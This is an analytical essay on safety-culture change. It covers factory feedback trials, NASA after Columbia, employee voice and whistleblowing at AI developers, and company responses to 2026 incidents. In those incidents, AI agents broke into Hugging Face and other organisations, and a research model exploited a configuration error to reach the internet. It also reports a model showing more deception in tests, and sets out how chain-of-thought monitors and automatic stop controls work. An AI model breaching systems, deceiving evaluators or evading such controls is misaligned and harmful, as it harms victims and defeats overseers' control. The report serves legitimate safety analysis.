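The supervisors changed quickly. Between the two rounds of calls, workers' average rating of how important safety seemed to their supervisor rose from 1.84 to 2.78 on a three-point scale, while the rating for speed fell from 2.27 to 1.41. The other results come from questionnaires and audits done several weeks before and after the twelve-week programme.

| Measure | Feedback teams, before and after | Control teams, before and after |
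| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety climate (1 to 5) | 3.32, 3.93 | 3.19, 3.29 |
| Safety behaviour, as workers reported it (1 to 5) | 2.81, 3.20 | 2.75, 2.93 |
| Workload (1 to 5) | 2.75, 2.37 | 2.73, 2.64 |
| Safety audit (1 to 10) | 6.01, 7.79 | 6.23, 6.09 |

The gain in safety climate, minus the control teams' small rise, is about half a point, or roughly 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is large for an hour or so of each supervisor's time. The audit scores are the most convincing evidence, because the two outside auditors did not know which teams had received feedback. The fall in workload is harder to interpret because Zohar and Polachek did not measure output. The teams may have become safer partly by producing less, which would matter to a company racing its competitors.

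The paper gives the average rating for messages about teamwork as 0.77, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. Zohar's (2014) conference slides list 14 teams in each group instead of 13. Zohar and Polachek also say their search found no earlier peer-reviewed trials of climate improvement, although Zohar had published one in 2002. These problems don't overturn the main result, but they are a reason to want replications by other researchers.

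Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn (2018), in *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention*, count only "a handful of studies" that tested an intervention on safety climate. They list eight, three of them Zohar's, and most of the eight worked through supervisors. The meta-analyses that Zohar and Polachek cite instead compare workplaces, and find that those with a better safety climate have better safety records. A 1996 meta-analysis by Krispin and Hantula, which Zohar and Luria cite, found strong effects from programmes that observe and reward workers' behaviour directly, but those programmes aim to change particular habits, not climate.

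### NASA's programme after Columbia

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Investigators concluded that NASA's history and culture had contributed as much as any technical failure. A year after the accident, NASA hired the consultancy BST to transform safety culture across the whole agency.

BST began by surveying NASA's employees, 45.2% of whom responded, and interviewing more than 120 people. Staff were strongly committed to safety in principle but not fully comfortable raising concerns with management. People higher in the organisation gave more favourable answers than those below them. CBS News reported that "Upward Communication" was one of the two lowest-scoring categories. After group sessions, people stayed behind or left written notes to say things they had not wanted to say in front of the others.

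BST planned to start with the most senior leaders and work downwards, on a timetable NASA had already set. It planned to use individual coaching, workshops and observation of managers' behaviour.

| Target | Deadline | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurable progress | Six months | Survey scores at the pilot sites rose between February and September 2004 |
| Significant transformation | One year | In February 2005, BST reported measurable improvement, but many staff at the pilot sites had noticed no change |
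| Broad change across the agency | Three years at most | NASA ended the contract in June 2005, after 16 months |

ISHN's *NASA's safety culture* (2005), the programme's own account, reports that after six months every score had risen at the Glenn and Stennis centres and in two directorates of the Johnson Space Center. BST's president said the process was working faster than many organisations had managed. But BST, the consultancy, was assessing its own work, and it reported no comparison with parts of NASA that the programme had not yet reached. The whole agency was also preparing to fly the shuttle again, which might have raised scores even without the programme.

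Managers' scores rose more than those of other staff, which BST expected because the early work had concentrated on managers. *Work Remains for NASA's Culture Change* reports that Sharon Thomas, a technical assistant in the space station programme, told a panel of NASA managers that better communication among managers didn't necessarily reach people at her level. An outside task group checking NASA's readiness to fly found that cultural and management changes lagged behind the technical ones, according to Warwick's *NASA's technical progress outstrips changes required in culture and management*.

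The programme then lost its sponsor when NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, left in February 2005. Michael Griffin succeeded him in April, and ISHN's *NASA pulls plug on culture change contract* (2005) reports that he quickly decided NASA no longer needed the consultants. The agency had paid about $4.5 million of a possible $10 million, according to Government Executive's *NASA cancels $10 million culture change contract* (2005). Every centre had been through at least one round of surveys and workshops, but BST said the culture change work had not yet reached most staff.

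NASA said it would continue the effort itself, and a spokesman for Griffin said the agency could do many of these things in-house. BST's chairman, Tom Krause, worried that some shuttle employees would take the cancellation to mean that managers disagreed with what the training had taught. His concern was reasonable if employees infer priorities from what managers do. A survey in 2007, four years after the accident, led NASA's senior managers to conclude that they could expect more on open communication, according to NASA Watch's *NASA Culture Survey*.

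NASA began with its senior leaders, and after half a year the change was clearest among managers. Zohar and Polachek began with the lowest level of management and found a change among workers within about five months. The two cases differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but they suggest that a programme for senior leaders alone reaches workers slowly. Starting with supervisors also has a weakness, as Zohar and Luria expected them to return to their old habits under pressure unless senior managers continued to prioritise safety.

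### The claim that culture change takes three to ten years

Managers and consultants often say that changing a culture takes three to ten years, usually without citing a study. NASA's programme shows how such a figure can arise. NASA set a three-year deadline before BST had finished its assessment, and BST then wrote a three-year plan to match. BST mentioned its work with hundreds of organisations but did not say how long change had taken in any of them. NASA stopped the programme after 16 months, so its experience can't confirm the figure either.

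Long follow-ups are rare because owners and leaders change. Zohar and Polachek had planned to return to their factory after a year, but had to cancel when the company changed owners. They had only an impression from casual conversations that the effect had lasted for at least some participants. At NASA, a new administrator ended the programme. A culture programme that takes three years needs leaders who stay that long, or successors who agree with them.

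Three to ten years may well be right as a guess about how long shared assumptions take to change. BST warned that a favourable climate often follows an accident and then fades if the underlying culture stays the same, and it speculated that this had happened at NASA after *Challenger*. But the claim is wrong if it means that nothing useful can change sooner, because supervised behaviour changed within three months in the refinery and safety climate improved within about five months in the 2014 trial. Zohar and Luria's longest reported follow-up is four months, so their results do not show that such gains last for years.

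### What carries over to AI developers

Employees of an AI developer also have to guess what their managers really want, so the basic mechanism should work there. Some of their daily habits resemble the ones on the factory checklists, such as how much access they give an AI agent (a model that can carry out tasks by itself), whether they look into an alert from a monitor, and whether they record a failed test or quietly run it again. A developer could copy the 2014 method almost unchanged by phoning a random sample of engineers and showing each team lead the answers. In the factory, one round of calls, the feedback sessions and the next round of calls took nine weeks in all, which would fit within a 78-day release cycle.

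Work at an AI developer is harder to supervise than work in a plant. *The effect of workers' visibility on effectiveness of intervention programs* proposes that supervisors have more incentive to talk about safety when a plant's layout lets them see their workers. A supervisor can see a missing earplug from across a hall, but the only sign that an AI agent has too much access may be one line in a settings file. Logs can make up for some of this if the manager understands them and has time to read them.

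The larger difficulty is that a few people at the top make the most important decisions. A team lead can insist on a complete test report, but she usually can't move a launch date that the chief executive has promised to investors. Zohar's trials changed the signal that supervisors sent to workers. The method used in those trials has no obvious equivalent for a chief executive, who takes signals from the board, investors and competitors.

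David Manheim, a researcher on AI policy and risk, gives broader reasons to doubt that AI developers can borrow their safety culture from other industries. Most safety cultures grew up around routines for present dangers, such as checklists and drills. People also take a danger more seriously when they meet it often or could be hurt by it themselves. Most AI risks are rare, lie in the future or fall on other people, so staff at AI developers are less likely to feel a sense of danger that routines could reinforce.

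Manheim adds that people in AI do not agree on what the risks are. They have inherited openness from academia and speed from start-ups, and companies have not been hiring people who care about safety culture. He suggests other ways to keep attention on danger, including formal risk analysis, red-teaming and audits, though he expects audits to help most where a company already prioritises safety.

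One reply to Manheim's argument, which predates the agent incidents of 2026, is that AI developers now get feedback far more often than it assumes. Companies now run agents on their own systems and monitor them, and OpenAI examines the alerts from internal use before it releases a model. When an agent tries to get round a restriction, a manager can ask about it the next morning. This could give a team regular practice in treating a warning as a reason to stop.

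The factory trials support that reply. Factory workers didn't get useful feedback from danger either, because most unsafe acts hurt nobody. Zohar and Luria treat this as the main reason people take risks, and their programme worked by adding quick feedback from people. So the rarity of disasters does not by itself prevent an AI developer from changing behaviour.

Alerts are still a limited substitute. A monitor detects only the kinds of misbehaviour it was designed to detect. If most alerts turn out to be harmless, staff may learn to dismiss them, which would be a form of normalisation of deviance. Alerts about agents also give no feedback on slower dangers, such as what a customer might do with a model a year after its release.

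Manheim's point about disagreement seems harder to answer. In each plant Zohar and Luria studied, safety officers and line managers first agreed on a list of no more than seven behaviours to observe. An AI developer could probably agree on such a list for how its staff run agents. But its managers would first have to agree on what counts as unsafe when deciding whether to continue training a more capable model, and feedback to supervisors can't settle that.

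## What employees of AI developers can change from inside

An AI developer's chief executive answers to a board and investors but also needs researchers whom competitors would gladly hire, so those researchers have some power too. They can raise concerns with managers, sign open letters, resign publicly or report to the authorities. Since 2024 they have won promises and new written rules this way, sometimes within a week, but examples of releases they stopped are much harder to find.

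*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes the choice these employees face. Members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Exit weakens voice when the people who care most about quality leave first, because the organisation loses its best critics. But the possibility of exit also strengthens voice. A manager has more reason to listen to a researcher who might resign, though the researcher can carry out that threat only once.

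A researcher who resigns in public tells lawmakers, customers and journalists something they could not have seen for themselves, but her employer loses someone who might have objected to the next model. Hirschman thought the choice between leaving and staying to object was especially awkward when an organisation's failures harm everybody. Unlike a driver who escapes a bad car by switching to a better make, a researcher who leaves an AI developer still has to live with whatever it builds, so she has a reason to keep pushing for change from outside.

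Staying can also be futile. Hirschman's example was the US government during the Vietnam War, where officials who opposed the war became known as the doubters. Their colleagues could feel that they had heard the other side, and learned to predict the doubters' objections and discount them. In-house critics at an AI developer could easily end up in the same position.

### Raising a concern with managers

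The best example of internal safety work stopping a release is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI cancelled the planned launch on 28 September 2026 after its own tests. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception. Test results from a developer's own staff can therefore keep a leading model off the market, at least when managers accept them.

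OpenAI's decision is weak evidence of a norm, though. It came eleven weeks after the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and many outsiders were watching by then. OpenAI also had another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to release the next day.

Concerns about monitoring had less visible effect. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read this text for signs of misbehaviour. This becomes harder if models do more of their reasoning in internal numbers instead of words. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, says he warned for months that the company was losing some of its ability to monitor models this way. OpenAI still began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after the technology news site The Information reported concerns about how well anyone could monitor it. Outsiders can't tell whether Korbak's warnings changed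 anything about the release.

Korbak was able to criticize OpenAI openly before it dismissed him around the end of September. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Korbak said he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers at the same time, including Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and the Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October 2026. A week later, the three published a four-page letter to the company's board and safety committees. They also posted their own accounts of what OpenAI had told them. The table draws on Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

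| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tomek Korbak | Main technical contact for METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's request | How he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong |
| Mikita Balesni | Worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to mean that he had leaked intellectual property | He denies leaking any |
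| Jasmine Wang | Programme manager on the safety team | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked |

Korbak believes the real reason OpenAI fired him was his warnings about monitoring. Balesni claims the company dismissed the three for putting safety before its near-term corporate interest, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. In their open letter, the three denied being The Information's source. They said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, and that Wang had told an executive when she opened a sensitive email by accident, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

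OpenAI says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. In a note of 9 October, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full, its research leaders said they had uncovered a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, forgives good-faith mistakes, and had supported the three researchers' work and championed their willingness to speak up. They would not give details because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct by all three, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the Hugging Face attack.

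Outsiders can't settle this dispute because OpenAI has withheld its evidence, though it may have sound legal and ethical reasons for doing so, as thezvi accepts. The three know what they did but say nobody specified the offence. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can find a real breach of its rules and still enforce those rules more strictly against a critic. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI has treated similar breaches by people who had not criticised it, but nobody has published that.

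OpenAI's history makes some observers suspicious. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports. Both had worked on the team responsible for keeping future, more intelligent systems under control. Aschenbrenner has since said that the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI fired him for taking security concerns to the board.

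The effect on other employees depends little on who is right, because they saw three outspoken colleagues leave without a stated offence. The three wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time and that staff no longer knew where they stood. If so, talking freely to outside safety organisations went from accepted to doubtful in about a week. Nobody has published a survey testing this, and the dismissed researchers are not neutral judges of their former colleagues' mood.

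The policy OpenAI describes is close to James Reason's just culture, but a just culture works only if employees know in advance which mistakes the company will forgive. The letter's most practical request was therefore for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

The letter's three main recommendations were that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside assessors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and other safety experts. The day before the letter became public, a research leader told staff that OpenAI "strongly agreed". thezvi points out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, and that employees will believe it only if the company makes a sacrifice to show that speaking up is safe. OpenAI signed agreements with outside assessors on 16 November, but it was already finalising them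 when the letter appeared, so the letter may have made no difference.

### Collective letters

Managers can't easily dismiss a thousand employees. In July 2026, employees of frontier developers circulated "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to pace AI development. It had 1,386 signatories. One of them, Wang, guessed that they made up 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers, which would put total staff at roughly 14,000 to 17,000.

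Within about two months, several chief executives publicly backed the idea. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed slowing frontier development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used to train frontier models, called Amodei's concerns a "distraction". The White House then summoned the heads of the largest companies, who signed a promise to police themselves.

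That is quick for a change in what companies say. It is unclear how much of the change the letter caused, because the Hugging Face attack happened in the same month and would have alarmed the same executives. The letter was also easy to support because it asked the government to act. A company could endorse it without delaying its own models, and a rule that bound every competitor would set each company back less than slowing down alone. A letter asking OpenAI to postpone its next release would have tested the employees' influence more.

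People who hope to change an organisation from below sometimes cite *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Damon Centola and colleagues, 2018). Centola's team put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, software paired up members of a group, showed each pair a photograph of a face, and rewarded them if they chose the same name for it. Nobody could see what the whole group was doing, but each group soon settled on one name.

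Centola's team then introduced confederates who insisted on a different name whatever their partners chose. Groups kept the old name unless confederates made up about 25% or more of the group, in which case most of the group switched. By Wang's estimate, a quarter of the staff at frontier developers would be about 3,500 to 4,300 people, which is two and a half to three times as many as signed the letter.

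That comparison flatters the letter, since signing once takes far less commitment than refusing to budge in round after round. The experiment also left out most of what makes a company hard to change:

- The players had no reason to prefer one name over another, and earned money simply by agreeing. Employees who own shares may gain from launching on time, so the old convention pays them even when they would like a new one.
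- No manager could remove the confederates or choose the name for everyone. A company can dismiss its most committed critics, and a few people decide whether to release a model.
- The players met at random. Safety researchers spend much of their time with one another, so they could be a large majority in their own team and almost absent from the meetings that set launch dates.

Growth can also dilute a committed group of employees. If the group makes up a quarter of a company's staff and the company doubles in size by hiring people who do not share the commitment, the group's share falls to an eighth.

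The result seems most relevant to habits that colleagues settle among themselves, such as whether to record a failed test before rerunning it. A quarter of an engineering team might well make recording failed tests the norm without the chief executive's help.

### Resigning in public

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more intelligent than people. When he resigned in May 2024, he said safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). His co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, left at the same time, and OpenAI broke up the team.

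That same week, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been making departing employees sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or risk losing their vested equity, which was often most of what they had earned. The practice went back to at least 2019. It became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April, refused to sign and described the terms to Vox. About a week later, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's equity and released most former employees from the promise. By the end of May, its board also had a new Safety and Security Committee, which in September 2024 gained the authority to delay a launch.

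So OpenAI dropped a rule that was at least five years old in about a week. It probably moved so fast because the rule was embarrassing once exposed and abolishing it didn't delay any product. The change was still valuable because it let later critics speak without losing their savings. Leike's complaint about priorities was different, and the people best placed to press it from inside kept leaving. Fortune (2024) listed eight more departures of safety researchers by late August, including co-founder John Schulman's.

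Resignations in February 2026 seem to have achieved less. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He gave no specific reason for leaving, so outsiders had little to act on. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, resigned over advertisements in ChatGPT and predicted that OpenAI would eventually break its promise to keep them from influencing answers, as Tech Brew (2026) reports. The advertisements went ahead, but her resignation was more useful to outsiders because anyone can check her prediction later.

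David Robinson gave a fuller account of OpenAI's culture from inside when he explained his resignation in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, under the headline "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". In his three and a half years at the company, he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches.

Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, finding out what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. He thought this made periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures were growing as the models became more capable. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes a passage in which he saw "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise" behind the practice. In Edgar Schein's terms, this optimism is an underlying assumption.

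He wanted AI companies to rely more on safety experts from fields such as nuclear power and aviation. He also wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking, and he wanted it before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. He wrote that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws", as quoted in Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. Yet he thought stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. These views are consistent if outside pressure gives managers a reason to change their assumptions but rules can't supply the new ones.

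Robinson felt he should have stayed and fought for a fundamental change in OpenAI's thinking, but said the speed of work made this nearly impossible. His 12 launches in three and a half years average about one every 106 days, compared with one every 78 days more recently. At this pace, people who finish the safety report for one model must soon start on the next.

More frequent releases give an employee more occasions to object, but that helps little if nobody has time to listen. As a rough illustration with invented figures, suppose she has a 5% chance of improving any one release decision. Over five releases, she has a 23% chance of improving at least one. If the rush between launches cuts her chance to 1% per release, her chance of improving at least one of the five falls to 5%.

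OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. It had just held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which gives the reply some support. But a company can pause whenever something goes wrong and still be reactive in the way Robinson described. His essay is one person's judgement, and he acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, although he said the decision to speak was his own. He had also spent years writing the company's safety reports, so he knew what they left out, but now that he has quit, he can't argue inside OpenAI over what the next one should include.

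### Reporting to the authorities

An employee can also speak to the authorities and keep her job, if the law protects her. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress warnings about risk, and to set up anonymous channels for reporting concerns. About 19 months after that request, on 1 January 2026, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, began requiring the largest developers to have anonymous channels.

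California's general whistleblower law, which predates SB 53, covers only employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. But much of what worries safety researchers is legal. Under SB 53, an employee can also report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if her employer has broken no law. She can report this to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone with authority inside the company, and the law forbids her employer to punish her for it.

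The company must tell an employee who makes an internal report each month what it is doing about it. It must also summarise such reports for its officers and directors every quarter, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Any officer or director accused in a report does not receive the summary. A quarter is longer than OpenAI's average release cycle, so a concern raised just after one summary could reach the full board after the model is on sale. An employee with an urgent concern would do better to take it directly to someone who can stop the launch.

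An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once she has shown a violation, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions, as Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* explains. If one of the three researchers dismissed by OpenAI showed a violation in court, OpenAI would have to produce the evidence it has so far kept private.

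SB 53's protection against retaliation covers employees who are responsible for assessing or managing AI risks, which probably includes Korbak and Balesni. But the act does not name outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, so conversations with METR would not count as protected reports. Korbak's internal warnings about monitoring might count, if a court agreed that losing the ability to monitor models is a specific and substantial danger. No court appears to have decided a question of this kind.

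Internet freedom advocates argue that after lobbying by AI companies, the final version of California's AI law no longer protects whistleblowers effectively, according to KALW's *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* (2026). The law also bars only agreements that stop covered employees from making the protected disclosures, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes, so a company may still be able to stop them from talking to a journalist.

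There is no public evidence yet that anyone has used these provisions. Employees may distrust them, or the provisions may be working, since a confidential report to the attorney general would leave no public trace. The act requires the attorney general to publish anonymised totals of employees' reports from 2027, which should give the first indication of how often employees use them.

The California Attorney General sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about losing control of AI, but its opening account of the case does not mention a confidential report from any of them.

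He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to describe the incidents in detail. OpenAI says it has investigated openly and engaged constructively with his office, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. No court has tested the allegations. If they are true, some OpenAI employees already know the details the attorney general has spent months seeking. SB 53 would protect those who work on risk if they told him about a catastrophic danger, but they would have to trust that protection soon after three colleagues lost their jobs over the handling of sensitive information.

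## What AI developers changed after the agent incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, and by 18 September Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed similar breaches by their own models. These incidents are the best test so far of how fast frontier AI developers can change, because several companies had the same kind of accident in the same year and gave dates for much of their response. OpenAI also released two leading models within 127 days of the attack.

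The companies adopted written rules, changed their behaviour, such as by stopping a training run, and reassigned people, computing power and tools to safety work. Moving a hundred engineers is harder to fake than publishing a rule, although a company can move them back later.

### What OpenAI did between August and November

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had carried out the intrusion Hugging Face had detected a week earlier, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The table lists what OpenAI did over the next four months. Most of the August entries come from Maundrill's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026), and most of the later ones come from EconoTimes and OpenAI's own posts.

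| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind | Known cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | Paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra until it met stricter security controls | Behaviour | Staff could not continue that work |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, and kept its largest planned run on hold | Behaviour | Delays to research |
| 26 August | Published its report on the attack, alongside METR's | Behaviour | Embarrassment, but no delay |
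| 3 September | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra | Return to normal business | None |
| 16 September | Published a framework for disclosing incidents | Rule | Little until there is an incident to disclose |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Behaviour | 11 days, and ground lost to competitors |
| 28 September | Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | Behaviour | The launch of a leading model |
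| 28 September | Published early guidelines for safety documentation during training | Rule, unfinished | None yet |
| 9 November | Introduced Control Room, a system for tracking and stopping AI workloads | Resource | Not disclosed |
| 18 November | Published its safeguards for research, internal use and public release | Rule, with some description of behaviour | Slower releases |

OpenAI's response suggests that a company can stop doing something dangerous within weeks but needs months to build a safer way to do it. OpenAI paused Astra 25 days after the attack ended, a step managers can take with an instruction. Its rules changed more slowly. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its safety framework, and in late September it was still working on a separate framework for training.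 It called full safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that other dangerous industries use, an "aspirational north star". Control Room took until 9 November, according to the list of posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page, which was 119 days after the attack, or about one and a half average release cycles.

Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said the August controls delayed work. However long it took to bring training runs up to the new requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads", Business Today quoted her as saying. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI later said that the September pause had also set it back against its competitors. OpenAI was arguing for common standards that would bind those competitors too, so it had a reason to stress the setback.

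OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, roughly a third of a release cycle, though the first covered only part of the company's training. The pauses were a real sacrifice, but they left no visible gap in OpenAI's leading releases.

GPT-6 Astra's release is harder to judge. On 18 August, work on the model was still on hold until OpenAI had moved it to systems that met the new security standard. OpenAI began releasing Astra 16 days later, 52 days after the attack ended. Perhaps the company worked fast, since researchers who can't run their experiments have a strong reason to help finish the migration. But the launch date might also have determined how long the security work could take. Telling which explanation is right would require OpenAI's internal schedule from July, which isn't public.

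### Automatic controls as a substitute for habit

By November, OpenAI was relying heavily on automatic controls. It trains research models without live internet access and has teams of its own models try to break through the barriers. If a frontier research model does reach the internet, a monitoring system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. A safety system called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt the job. Output from frontier research models also stops if Control Room becomes unavailable, so the work doesn't continue unsupervised.

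This kind of change depends less on culture than most of the practices in the factory trials did. An automatic pause works from the day engineers switch it on, whatever the researchers think of it. It also removes one chance for someone under pressure to decide that an alert can wait until the run finishes. For a company that releases a model every 78 days and may need years to change its assumptions, making such changes is probably the best use of the first few months after an accident.

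Still, people decide how sensitive the monitors are, when to restart the work, and whether a model that keeps setting off alerts should go on sale. They also have to set up the barriers correctly. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI does not claim the barriers are impossible to breach. An engineer who trusts the automatic stop may check her own settings less carefully.

One of the November safeguards does depend on employees' habits. OpenAI employees can flag a safety incident for possible public disclosure, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. This rule could support what James Reason called a reporting culture if enough employees use it, though the dismissals of three outspoken safety researchers may discourage them. OpenAI could show how the rule is used by publishing how many incidents employees flag and how many of those it discloses.

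### What Anthropic did

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had broken into three organisations, which its staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. A month later it became the second leading developer to reveal a pause in training (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The later steps became public mainly through Dario Amodei's essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he calls them first steps towards voluntarily following the legislation he proposes.

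| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind | Known cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February to June | Held back its Mythos model | Behaviour | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account |
| 30 July | Disclosed three breaches | Behaviour | Embarrassment and staff time |
| August | Paused some training for several weeks and halted external cybersecurity evaluations | Behaviour | Several weeks on the affected work |
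| By 26 October | Decided to delay pretraining its next model | Behaviour | At least six weeks on that model |
| By 30 November | Moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, and began moving more than 100 others | Resource | Their work on more capable models |
| By 30 November | Set up restricted computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 security issues | Resource | Not disclosed |
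| By 30 November | Postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of one | Behaviour | "Costly delays", in Amodei's words |
| 30 November | Announced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successors | Rule, as an experiment | Up to two weeks of some research per model |

Anthropic has postponed the release of certain newer models that had not met its standards for more capable systems, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Pretraining is also on hold, but smaller research projects are continuing. Some headlines made the postponed releases sound like a general halt, but Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also notes that the company had kept updating its top models, most recently three weeks before the essay.

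The staff moves may be better evidence of a change than the pretraining delay, which has attracted the most attention. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post about the essay asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay would have disrupted little of the company's work. Another commenter argued that the delay was only one of several sacrifices the company made, and pointed to the researchers moving from capabilities to safety work.

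Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the first group of staff came mainly from the reinforcement-learning, pretraining and inference teams (inference means running a trained model), and that the second includes senior technical team leaders. A company competing to release models quickly would least want to spare these people. Anthropic hasn't said how long they will stay, and a hundred people could be a large or small share of the teams they left.

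These moves might also affect norms, though this is speculation. Zohar's factory trials suggest that people learn what matters from their immediate boss. A team leader who spends six months on security could take new habits back to her pretraining team, but she could also bring that team's attitude to deadlines into the security work.

Fixing the 18,000 security issues was useful, but the number is weak evidence of how careful the staff have become, because it depends on how good the AI tools are and how many faults had built up. Amodei says the number is typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry.

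### Signs that habits changed

The clearest improvement is in OpenAI's detection of unauthorized access by its own models. In July, OpenAI learned of a serious breach through the victim, Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. About two months later, in September, OpenAI's monitors caught a smaller breach, in which a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

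OpenAI's managers also became more willing to accept delays when going ahead would have been easier commercially. The September breach was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, yet the company responded with a broad 11-day pause. It then withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers were concerned about unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic says it went further, delaying pretraining even though, as Amodei wrote in the passage StanislavKrym quotes, the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" or to a credible concern about one. He has promised to extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One would expect a company where caution had become a norm to stop before anything went wrong, but this is also the step outsiders are least able to check, because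 there is no accident report to compare with the company's account.

Anthropic's earlier decision to hold Mythos back is in some ways more persuasive, because it delayed the release by four months and came before the Hugging Face attack put the whole industry under scrutiny. But the public account comes from Amodei, who was defending his company's record at the time (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”*). And because a few leaders made the decision, it doesn't show what most employees expect of one another.

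### Signs that they did not

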